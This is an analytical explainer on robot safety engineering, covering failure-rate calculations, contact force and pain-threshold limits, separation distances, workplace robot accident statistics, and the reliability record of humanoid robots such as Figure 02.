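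Small differences between PFH figures mean little. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* offers formulas as an alternative to the table and notes that different methods can give different values for the same circuit.

### The whole stop function and its certificate

With medium coverage, the external circuit contributes 1.34 × 10⁻⁷ and the arm 1.20 × 10⁻⁷, so the complete protective stop has a PFH of 2.54 × 10⁻⁷. With low coverage, the total would be 4.55 × 10⁻⁷. Both totals are within PL d.

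Universal Robots gives the same 1.20 × 10⁻⁷ for most of the arm's other safety functions, including its limits on joint position and speed. It gives 1.30 × 10⁻⁷ for the emergency stop and 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ for the force limit. The functions probably share most of their hardware. If so, one fault could disable several of them, and adding their figures would count that fault several times.

TÜV NORD (2019), a German testing organisation, certified the safety system of four e-Series arms, including the UR5e, as category 3 and PL d under the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The certificate does not cover the light curtain, the wiring or the position of the tray. It ran until July 2024, so the buyer of a new arm should ask for a current one.

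### Why the number leaves out design and software errors

Random hardware failures come from physical decay, as when a contact welds or a transistor shorts. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but many similar relays in similar service will fail at a fairly steady average rate, which a designer can measure and use in a formula.

Design and software errors, called systematic failures, have no such rate. Suppose the program restarts the arm as soon as the light curtain is clear. A worker who steps right through the curtain and stands beside the fixture is then in the path of a moving robot. This error will recur every time, on every robot that runs the program. A second channel with the same program won't prevent it, and neither will more reliable relays, because they will still carry out the wrong command.

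The standard therefore controls these errors through the development process. For software, Hauke and colleagues list the steps: a written specification, a modular design, tests of each module and of the whole, validation against the specification, and control over every later change. The performance level requires these steps, so a circuit with a calculated hardware PFH of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ does not have PL d if its software was badly developed. The 2025 edition of their guide has a full chapter on managing this process, placed before the chapters on circuit design.

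The weakness of this approach is that nobody can use evidence of a well-run process to calculate how many bugs remain. Two manufacturers can both claim PL d based on similar hardware figures, even if their software differs considerably in quality. The difficulty is greater for software trained on data, which has no written rules for a reviewer to check.

### What PL d permits across 10,000 robots

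Ten thousand robots that each run 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20 million hours. At PL d, they would have 2 to 20 dangerous failures of the protective stop a year. PL c would allow up to 60, and PL e fewer than two. With the tray's PFH of 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, the expected number is about five.

Each of these failures is a loss of the whole stop function, because in a category 3 circuit one channel keeps working when the other fails. The loss causes an injury only if someone reaches in before the fault is found, the arm is moving toward the person's hand at that moment, the person is too slow to avoid it, and the contact is hard enough to do damage.

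Suppose, for illustration, that the arm is moving toward the hand on one visit in ten, that the worker fails to pull away half the time, and that one contact in five causes a lasting injury. The chance of a lasting injury is then 1 in 100 for each visit to a robot whose stop has failed. If every worker notices on the first visit that the arm has kept moving, and has it shut down, five failures a year across all 10,000 robots lead to about one lasting injury in 20 years. If workers instead keep using the robot for an eight-hour shift, with 48 visits, the chance for each failed robot rises to 38% and the fleet has about two lasting injuries a year, even though the PFH is the same.

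Workers can also get hurt when the stop works as designed, if the light curtain is too close to the fixture for the arm to stop in time.

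## Contact limits and separation distances for people near a moving arm

A protective stop prevents injury only if the arm halts before it reaches the person or hits them too gently to do harm. Workplaces without fences rely on one or both of these conditions. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people but moves slowly enough to keep the force and pressure below set limits. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows or stops before contact.

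In 2016, ISO published limits and formulas for both methods in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It moved most of that content into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. The separation distance is now in a normative annex, and the contact limits are in an informative one. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits carried over unchanged.

### Clamping and free contact

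ISO uses the term "quasi-static contact" when the arm traps part of the body, such as a hand against a fixture, and "transient contact" when it hits a part that can move away, such as a shoulder in open space. People tolerate more force in a brief impact, so ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the quasi-static limit for transient contact, except at the skull, forehead and face.

Assessors disagree about when contact counts as clamping. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) describes two readings of the specification. One applies the higher force limit to the first half-second of any contact, even if the hand is trapped, while the other applies it only if the person can pull away. The first reading therefore permits twice as much initial force on a trapped hand.

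Each part of the body has both a force limit and a pressure limit. According to IBF Solutions, pressure matters most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force matters most for large areas such as the side of an arm. The permitted force is the pressure limit times the contact area, up to the force limit. For the back of the hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 190 newtons per square centimetre and 140 newtons when the hand is clamped, so pressure is the stricter limit for contact areas below about 0.7 square centimetres.

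### The pain experiments

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine called an algometer pressed a square probe with rounded edges against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 5 newtons a second, or by 2 at the temple, chewing muscle and neck, until the volunteer pressed a button when the pressure first became painful. A film of 184 sensor cells on the probe recorded the distribution of pressure.

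Pain thresholds varied widely between body parts and between volunteers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary of the project, gives a median threshold of 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 at the pad of the index finger. At the finger, the most sensitive tenth of volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 102 or more. Women had lower force thresholds than men, and metal workers mostly had higher ones than other volunteers.

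The Mainz team left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes. They tested only slow clamping. Some people declined to take part because they feared pain, so the sample probably over-represents less anxious people.

Behrens and Pliske (2019) report in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that ISO set the limit for each point on the body at the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. Three quarters of the volunteers had a threshold at or below that value, so most of them would have felt some pain at the limit.

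Many of the other limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional and came from the literature and estimated factors. To replace these limits, the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, tested 112 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. For clamping, Behrens and Pliske used the same kind of algometer as in the Mainz tests. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept volunteers from tensing before the blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone faint, so the limits for it are estimates based on the chewing muscle.

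The table gives some of the resulting limits, with the Mainz pressure limits for comparison.

| Body point | Mainz clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer clamping force (N) | Fraunhofer impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Palm, weaker hand | 260 | 70 | 160 | 360 |
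| Back of weaker hand | 190 | 180 | 140 | 250 |

The two teams' force thresholds for the same probe agreed much better than their pressures, which suggests that the pressures differ because of how the teams measured or analysed them. Neither team's film covered the whole probe, so both had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz pressures represent people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend their own for future standards. They also found that impact force limits ranged from 1.1 to 2.8 times the clamping limits, so ISO's method of doubling the clamping limit sets the impact limit too high for some parts of the body. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees have the new results and will take them into account in the next revision.

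### From a force limit to a speed

The designer has to limit the arm's speed before any contact occurs. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that stopping the arm after it detects a contact comes too late to reduce the first peak of force much.

Zanella and colleagues derive the permitted speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part has a mass m_H and is at rest, and its soft tissue is a spring of stiffness k. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

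μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk).

The peak force is the same whether or not the two bodies bounce apart, because any rebound comes after the peak. A body part that is held in place acts like an infinitely heavy mass, so μ becomes m_R.

Zanella and colleagues use the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm. ISO/TS 15066 estimates an arm's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the payload, which comes to 5.545 kg for an empty Panda. The specification gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a free-contact limit of 280 newtons. The reduced mass is then 0.54 kg, and the permitted speed is

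280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s.

The chest has the same force limit but a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The reduced mass is 4.87 kg and the permitted speed is 0.80 m/s. The table also lists the speeds for clamped contact, which are calculated from the lower force limit and the robot's full effective mass. The inputs for the face come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

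| Body part | Clamping force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed, free contact | Speed, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The arm may move faster near a free hand than near a chest because the hand is light and recoils. If the hand is trapped and cannot recoil, the permitted speed falls by more than four fifths. Even at the standard reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the arm would press a trapped hand with about 160 newtons. If the arm might hit any part of a person, the speed limit for the face applies because it is the lowest.

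Zanella and colleagues give higher speeds for this arm, about 2.0 m/s for a free hand and 0.9 m/s for the chest, so they must have used different force or stiffness values for these two regions. The choice of pain data can make a larger difference. Using the Fraunhofer impact limit of 110 newtons for the breastbone lowers the permitted chest speed from 0.80 to 0.32 m/s.

The method has two further weaknesses. In Zanella and colleagues' reading, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but still models the body part as free to recoil. That would permit 0.69 m/s for the hand, but at that speed a hand that could not move would be subjected to about 450 newtons, more than three times the limit. ISO's estimate of the robot's effective mass is also approximate, because the true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. The true value is usually lower than the estimate,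 so the permitted speed is slower than necessary, but in some poses it is higher and the permitted speed is unsafe.

Measurements on the finished application can correct for these errors. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that a collaborative arm whose touch-sensitive soft skin was wired to the emergency stop could move at 0.45 m/s, whereas the specification's clamping formula gave 0.13 m/s.

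### The objection to pain thresholds

Thresholds based on when healthy volunteers feel pain may not protect other people from injury. Both research groups excluded people with health conditions that might put them at risk, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results cannot readily be transferred to sick people. ISO 10218-2 assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, but some working adults bruise easily or have nerve damage that dulls pain.

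The usual defence of pain-based limits is that pain does not have to predict injury, as long as it starts first. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) relied on this assumption when they tested 90 Korean men for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. The Mainz experiment supports it for healthy people, since 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, all of them minor. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 40 men, for whom pain began on average at 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the part of the body. The most they could bear ranged from 90 to 430 newtons, which suggests a considerable margin between the first pain and severe pain. Zanella and colleagues point out that data on mild injuries come mainly from corpses, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, so limits based directly on injury would rest on poorer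 evidence.

This reply supports the thresholds better than the limits. Each test stopped at the volunteer's threshold, whereas the limit is the third quartile of the whole group's thresholds. At the finger pad, the third quartile must lie between 58 and 102 newtons, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the force by which the most sensitive tenth had stopped. The experiments therefore did not show what a force at the limit does to sensitive people. Repetition may matter too, since the bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements.

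The limits are therefore a reasonable maximum for rare, accidental contact with healthy adults, but the evidence does not justify letting an arm bump into people routinely. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 itself treats any unintended contact as a hazard.

### What tools and workpieces change

Even if an arm maker rounds the arm's edges and limits its force, the gripper that the integrator adds, or a part it holds, can concentrate that force on a small area. Suppose the edge of a part presses on the back of a trapped hand over only 0.2 cm². The pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre then reduces the permitted force from 140 to 38 newtons, and the permitted speed of the Panda from 0.22 to 0.06 m/s. An arm set to stop at 140 newtons would exert 700 newtons per square centimetre before reacting.

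Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the pressure is even. Muttray and colleagues found that most of the force on soft tissue passed through the corners and edges of their nominally flat probe.

A load also adds its full mass to the robot's effective mass. With a 3 kg workpiece, the Panda's permitted speed falls from 0.80 to 0.67 m/s for contact with a chest that is free to move, and from 0.22 to 0.17 m/s for contact with a clamped hand. A long workpiece can create a new clamping point by closing a gap that was safe when the gripper was empty. A gripper may also crush a finger while the arm stands still.

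The pain tests applied pressure straight into the skin, whereas a moving edge can also drag across it. A draft ISO technical report on contact with machinery in general groups sliding contact separately, but it went back to the committee in February 2026. An arm with a blade or a hot part may not be safe at any useful speed, so the integrator has to keep it away from people.

### Working out the separation distance

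In speed and separation monitoring, the arm must come to rest before a person walking towards it can reach it. The required distance S is the sum of everything that can close the gap in the meantime:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z.

- v_h is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, if the system does not measure it.
- T_r is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking.
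- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking to rest.
- v_r is the arm's speed towards the person.
- B is the distance the arm travels while braking.
- C is how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them.
- Z is the uncertainty in the positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, the sensor and controller react in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes evenly to rest in 0.4 seconds. A laser scanner watches a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor. It detects legs, so a person may already be reaching well past the edge of the zone. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, allows 1.12 m for this. Let the position errors be 0.10 m for the person and 0.02 m for the arm. Then

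S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.20 + 1.12 + 0.12 = 2.34 m.

The person's walking accounts for 0.80 m of the separation distance and the arm's movement for 0.30 m. An extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm, because both the person and the arm keep moving at full speed, while the same increase in stopping time adds 21 cm.

If the arm can reach 1 m in any direction from its base, the zone is a circle with a radius of 1 m plus S:

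| Case | Separation distance | Floor area |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.34 m | 35 m² |
| Reaction takes 0.4 s instead of 0.1 s | 3.12 m | 53 m² |
| Stop takes 0.8 s instead of 0.4 s | 3.18 m | 55 m² |
| Both delays | 3.96 m | 77 m² |
| Arm moves at 0.25 m/s, with the original reaction time and braking | 1.60 m | 21 m² |

The slower sensor requires another 18 m² of clear floor around a single arm, and that space may cost more than a faster sensor. Slowing the arm saves space, but even an arm that stopped instantly would need 1.24 m of separation to allow for position errors and a person's reach. A sensor that locates hands as well as legs could reduce that allowance.

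The monitoring is a safety function and needs a performance level, just as the protective stop does. The formula also assumes that the machine stays where it stopped, but a robot that can fall over may not.

Integrators can combine the two methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that most force-limiting schemes assume contact is always possible, so the arm moves slowly even when the room is empty. Some researchers instead switch methods according to distance. The arm in the example could run at 1 m/s while everyone stayed beyond 2.34 m, then slow to a safe contact speed as someone approached. If the arm might reach the person's face, that speed could be as low as 0.10 m/s.

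## Deaths and injuries involving workplace robots

In January 1979, a storage robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. It was the first robot-related death in the United States. In a later dispute over the death, Sullivan, the presiding judge at Michigan's court of appeals, wrote that Williams had entered the third level of a robotic storage area to investigate a malfunction. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams was taking a part from a storage bin when the one-ton robot's arm struck him on the head. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

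Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the robot's maker, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million. Another defendant, not the family, had brought a claim against Ford as a third-party defendant. The trial court refused to dismiss that claim, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

If the family was right, the robot had no safety function that could fail, so engineers could not have calculated a PFH (dangerous failures of a safety function per hour) for it. Later accident records help to show how often people are hurt by the kinds of failure that engineers do calculate.

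### Four sets of figures

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 such deaths over those 26 years. Layne works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute. The data come from a national census of fatal work injuries, which combines sources such as death certificates, news reports and official investigations. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

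Of the 41 deaths, 32 were in manufacturing, including 12 in plants that make vehicles and other transport equipment. Nineteen deaths occurred in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew about eightfold between 1993 and 2017.

Layne believes the search missed some deaths because some descriptions were short and the keywords left out terms such as "manipulator". *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, an article by the law firm Orr & Reno, cites an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's count is 20 deaths lower despite covering two more years, probably because the two counts used different definitions of a robot-related death.

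Since January 2015, US employers covered by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have had to report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The reports leave out broken bones that did not need a hospital stay. They also leave out most accidents in states that run their own safety agencies, such as Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred.

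The largest and most recent collection of injuries comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims. Of these, 85% involved no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

"Robot-related" is used broadly here. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and another tenth were for slips, trips and falls. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

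Claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they had no count of robots or working hours to test this. Injuries in American workplaces in general had also fallen by 2020.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured their operators. The yearly number ranged from 27 to 49, and 355 of the accidents were in manufacturing. The paper puts this at more than twice the number in OECD countries, but the comparison does not account for how many robots each country uses, and South Korea uses an unusually large number for its size.

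European evidence is harder to compare with these figures. Suresh and colleagues list earlier accident studies from Germany, Sweden and Finland, and cite German research in which exposure to robots reduced disability by 5%. Robots can prevent injuries by taking over heavy or dangerous work, but none of the four sets of figures includes the injuries prevented.

### Stationary, mobile and collaborative robots

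Most recorded accidents involve stationary robots:

| Data | Total | Stationary | Mobile | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) | 0 |
| US severe-injury accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) | 0 |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) | 75 (7%) |

These shares do not show that mobile robots are safer, since factories had far fewer of them for most of the period. The severe-injury reports cover the latest years and have the highest share of cases involving mobile robots, possibly because the number of mobile robots has grown.

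The figures for collaborative robots are much less dependable. Suresh and colleagues classify 815 of the Ohio claims (76%) as collaborative, which they describe in their abstract as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications". Such arms were rare for at least the first half of the period, so it is implausible that they were the main cause of robot injuries in Ohio, as a literal reading would imply.

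The coding probably explains this. Reviewers read descriptions of one to three sentences and chose between "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" and "undetermined". Their example of an autonomous robot is a driverless vehicle that ran over a worker's hand. They could therefore have counted a conventional welding robot as collaborative if a worker was loading its parts, and welders made more of the claims than any other occupation. The 76% figure shows that people were often working with the robot when they got hurt, but it can't be used to judge robot arms with built-in limits on force and speed.

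Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. None of the US studies gives a separate figure for force-limited arms, so the accident data cannot be used to test the contact limits that designers use for these arms.

### Maintenance and normal operation

Layne found that someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths, or 59%. The true share is probably higher, because earlier descriptions were less detailed. They mentioned maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period, compared with 16 of 22 in the second. The official event code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning covers only 11 of the deaths, so a count based on the codes alone would miss many maintenance deaths.

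"Maintenance" here includes much more than planned servicing. In 12 of the 17 cases where the description includes the task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Unreliable robots need this work most often, so better reliability could prevent deaths even without changes to the safety functions.

Some of the other 17 deaths may also have happened during maintenance that the descriptions didn't mention. Layne notes that OSHA cites Japanese and Swedish findings that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming.

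### What caused the accidents

Investigators usually recommend lockout, which means cutting the power and padlocking the switch so that nobody can restore it while a person is in danger. Layne describes four deaths in which workers came into contact with a robot that nobody had properly shut down or locked out:

- In a case that NIOSH investigated in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without turning off the power, and the arm struck him.
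- In Nebraska, someone or something accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a machine operator.
- In Michigan, an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools.
- In Washington state, a laser-guided forklift restarted while a warehouse worker was removing debris from it, and crushed the worker.

The first was an entry into a live cell, and the other three were unexpected starts. Missing lockout contributed to all four, so the categories overlap and their shares would add up to more than 100%.

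Bypassed guards and failed safety components are harder to assess because neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded them. Layne found that only ten of the 41 death records mentioned a cell, cage or light curtain. In Ohio, 150 claims involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, but reviewers could not tell whether the robot was caged in the other 590. Knowing that an injury happened inside a cage also does not show how the person got in.

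PFH covers only random hardware failures. It does not cover a worker climbing over a fence where no sensor can detect the entry, or a robot correctly resuming its program after someone cleans its sensor, because no component has failed in either case. But a welded relay contact could cause an unexpected start that looks the same to a witness, and a two-sentence description would not reveal the difference. Some of the recorded accidents may therefore have begun with a random hardware failure.

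The known cases suggest that safety circuit failures cause a minority of deaths. In most of the clearly described accidents, a person was close to a robot that still had power, and the remedy was lockout or a better way to clear the fault from outside. To determine the exact share of deaths, investigators would have to test the safety circuit after each accident and publish the results.

### Why there is no rate per robot-hour

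Any death rate per robot-hour is unreliable because there is no dependable count of either deaths or hours. Layne found nine deaths for 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year. Orr & Reno quote an estimate, published in 2021, of 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. Nobody records how many hours these robots run. The rate would be one death per 340 million robot-hours if each robot ran for 2,000 hours a year, and one per billion if each ran for 6,000.

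Chance adds more uncertainty, since nine deaths in five years could plausibly occur if the true average for such a period were between about four and 17. The two counts also cover different machines, because Layne includes driverless forklifts, which the usual count of industrial robots excludes.

In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2019), NIOSH said that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries made it hard to establish how often these injuries happen. Investigators in Washington state have had to search injury records by keyword, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

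Even a correct injury rate per robot-hour would be a poor measure of the danger to a person nearby, because a fenced arm may run for days without anyone entering its cell, while a collaborative arm may have someone beside it all day. A fair comparison would divide injuries by the hours that people spend within reach of each type of robot, but very few plants measure those hours.

The death count cannot confirm or refute a calculated probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), because few failed stops lead to an injury. If each of the 310,000 robots had one protective stop at performance level d and ran for 2,000 hours a year, the permitted failure rates would produce roughly 60 to 600 dangerous failures a year. Those rates could still be right even though fewer than two deaths a year are recorded from all causes.

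### Humanoids and the Figure lawsuit

Figure AI, a Californian company, develops humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

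Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post, gives a detailed account of the complaint. Its main safety allegations are these:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- A malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, left a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missed an employee.
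- A robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head.
- Employees stood near the robots without the necessary barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.
- Figure removed or downgraded safety features, including certification of the emergency stop.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and his allegations are false. Gruendel says he received a pay rise and a favourable review weeks before he lost his job on 2 September 2025. No court had tried any of the claims by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

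The claim about force is hard to evaluate without knowing the body part, the robot's speed and the pain threshold used in the comparison. Twenty times the clamping limit would be 1,300 newtons for the face, where the limit is 65 newtons, and 2,800 newtons for the chest, where it is 140. Many conventional industrial arms could also fracture a skull, which is why plants put them behind fences. The more serious allegations, if true, are that people stood close to the robots without barriers and could not rely on the emergency stop.

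The reported allegations describe near misses but no injuries, and the US accident studies do not identify any injury by a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, because the studies have no separate category for humanoids and use data that end between 2017 and 2022, before factories used humanoids in any number. The studies also would not include a near miss like the one at the refrigerator.

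To show with 95% confidence that humanoid robots injure people less than once per million working hours, a fleet would have to run for about 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 humanoids, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 18 months to do that.

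## Figure 02 at BMW: what a humanoid's factory record says about reliability

In 2025, two Figure 02 robots, Figure AI's second-generation humanoids, loaded sheet metal in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the work in more detail than most humanoid makers offer, but it gives no count of failures, so nobody outside the company can calculate the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF). The published totals still limit how reliable anyone can claim the robots were.

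In each cycle, a robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Conventional six-axis arms then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. Figure reports that the robots worked 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The customer, BMW Group, gives the same totals. Its confirmation is useful because, according to the *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a market-research page from New Market Pitch, Fortune had earlier accused Figure of inflating the robots' role at the plant.

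Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, and BMW says ten. But 1,250 hours is only 25 weeks of five ten-hour shifts, and one robot working full shifts for 11 months would have run for nearly 2,400 hours. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime", which fits the total much better, so the robots probably worked part-time or on tests for the rest of the period. If the total covers both robots, each may have run for only about 625 hours.

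### Targets and results

Figure set targets for speed, accuracy and interventions:

| Measure | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| All three parts placed correctly | More than 99% of cycles in each shift | None |
| Interventions | Zero per shift | None |
| Hardware failures | None stated | "Minimal", with the forearm failing most |

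Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure had shared no data on how well the robots met these goals. Others have since reported the targets as results. New Market Pitch, for example, credits Figure 02 with more than 99% accuracy.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that is roughly one cycle every 150 seconds. At the target of 84 seconds per cycle, the robots could have completed about 53,600 cycles, so they did only a little over half that much work. They may still have met the target, since a robot that loads its parts on time may then have to wait for the next car or for a stopped line to restart.

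### What 99% success means over a shift

A 10-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. With a 99% success rate, about four of them fail. The average time between failed cycles is

cycle time / (1 − success rate) = 84 / 0.01 = 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours.

A cycle counts as a success only if all three parts are in place. If errors are independent, the robot has to place each part correctly 99.7% of the time to complete 99% of its cycles.

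The targets for accuracy and interventions are compatible only if the robot can usually recover from a failed cycle by itself. If every failed cycle needed a person, a robot with a 99% success rate would get through about one shift in 75 without help. To do so in 19 shifts out of 20, it would need a success rate of 99.988%.

A robot that drops a part may still be in perfect working order, so the 2.3 hours between failed cycles is not an MTBF for its hardware. It is closer to the figure a production manager needs, because a misplaced part can stop a welding fixture just as a broken robot wrist can.

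### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose that Figure 02 had run for all 1,250 hours without any hardware failure. At a constant failure rate, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−T/MTBF). An engineer who wants 95% confidence rejects any MTBF that would make the run less than 5% likely. The lowest MTBF that survives this test satisfies

e^(−T/MTBF) = 0.05, so MTBF = T / ln 20 ≈ T / 3.

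A perfect record over 1,250 hours would therefore demonstrate an MTBF of only about 417 hours. The true value could be much higher, but the run would be too short to show it. A robot with an MTBF of 2,000 hours would have a 54% chance of a perfect record over the same period, and one with an MTBF of 10,000 hours would have an 88% chance.

Figure 02 had at least one failure, and probably more, since Figure could rank the parts that failed. The table shows how the conclusion would change with the number of failures.

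| Hardware failures in 1,250 hours | Estimated MTBF | MTBF demonstrated with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 417 hours |
| 1 | 1,250 hours | 263 hours |
| 3 | 417 hours | 161 hours |
| 10 | 125 hours | 74 hours |

"Minimal" could describe any of these rows. Even with ten failures, Figure 02 would be far more reliable than the research robots of two decades ago. In a 2003 study of 13 mobile robots, Carlson and Murphy found an average MTBF of about 8 hours.

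To support a claimed MTBF of 10,000 hours, a maker needs about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure. One robot working 2,500 hours a year would take 12 years. A hundred robots working 50 hours a week could do it in six weeks, but each would have run for only 300 hours, so the test would not show how gears and cables wear over longer use. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 47,000 hours.

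Changing a robot's design also weakens the evidence from earlier operating hours. Figure has retired Figure 02 and rebuilt the wrist electronics for its successor, Figure 03. The redesign was a sensible response to the forearm failures, but the new wrist needs its own operating record.

### Records from other humanoids

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, has published the clearest sign of improvement. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (March 2026) reported on a three-hour trial of two humanoids at the company's car plant. The robots loaded self-tapping nuts with a 90.2% success rate, at 76 seconds per cycle. Only about 142 cycles fit into three hours at that pace. If the success rate is based on that many attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%.

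Four months later, the success rate at the same station had reached 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi puts this one percentage point below its human workers, which means the robots fail twice as often, on 2% of attempts rather than 1%. On two newer tasks, sorting console panels and folding parts bins, the robots succeed 90% of the time. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Lei Jun, as saying that the mean time between failures (MTBF) is steadily improving, but Lei gave no number.

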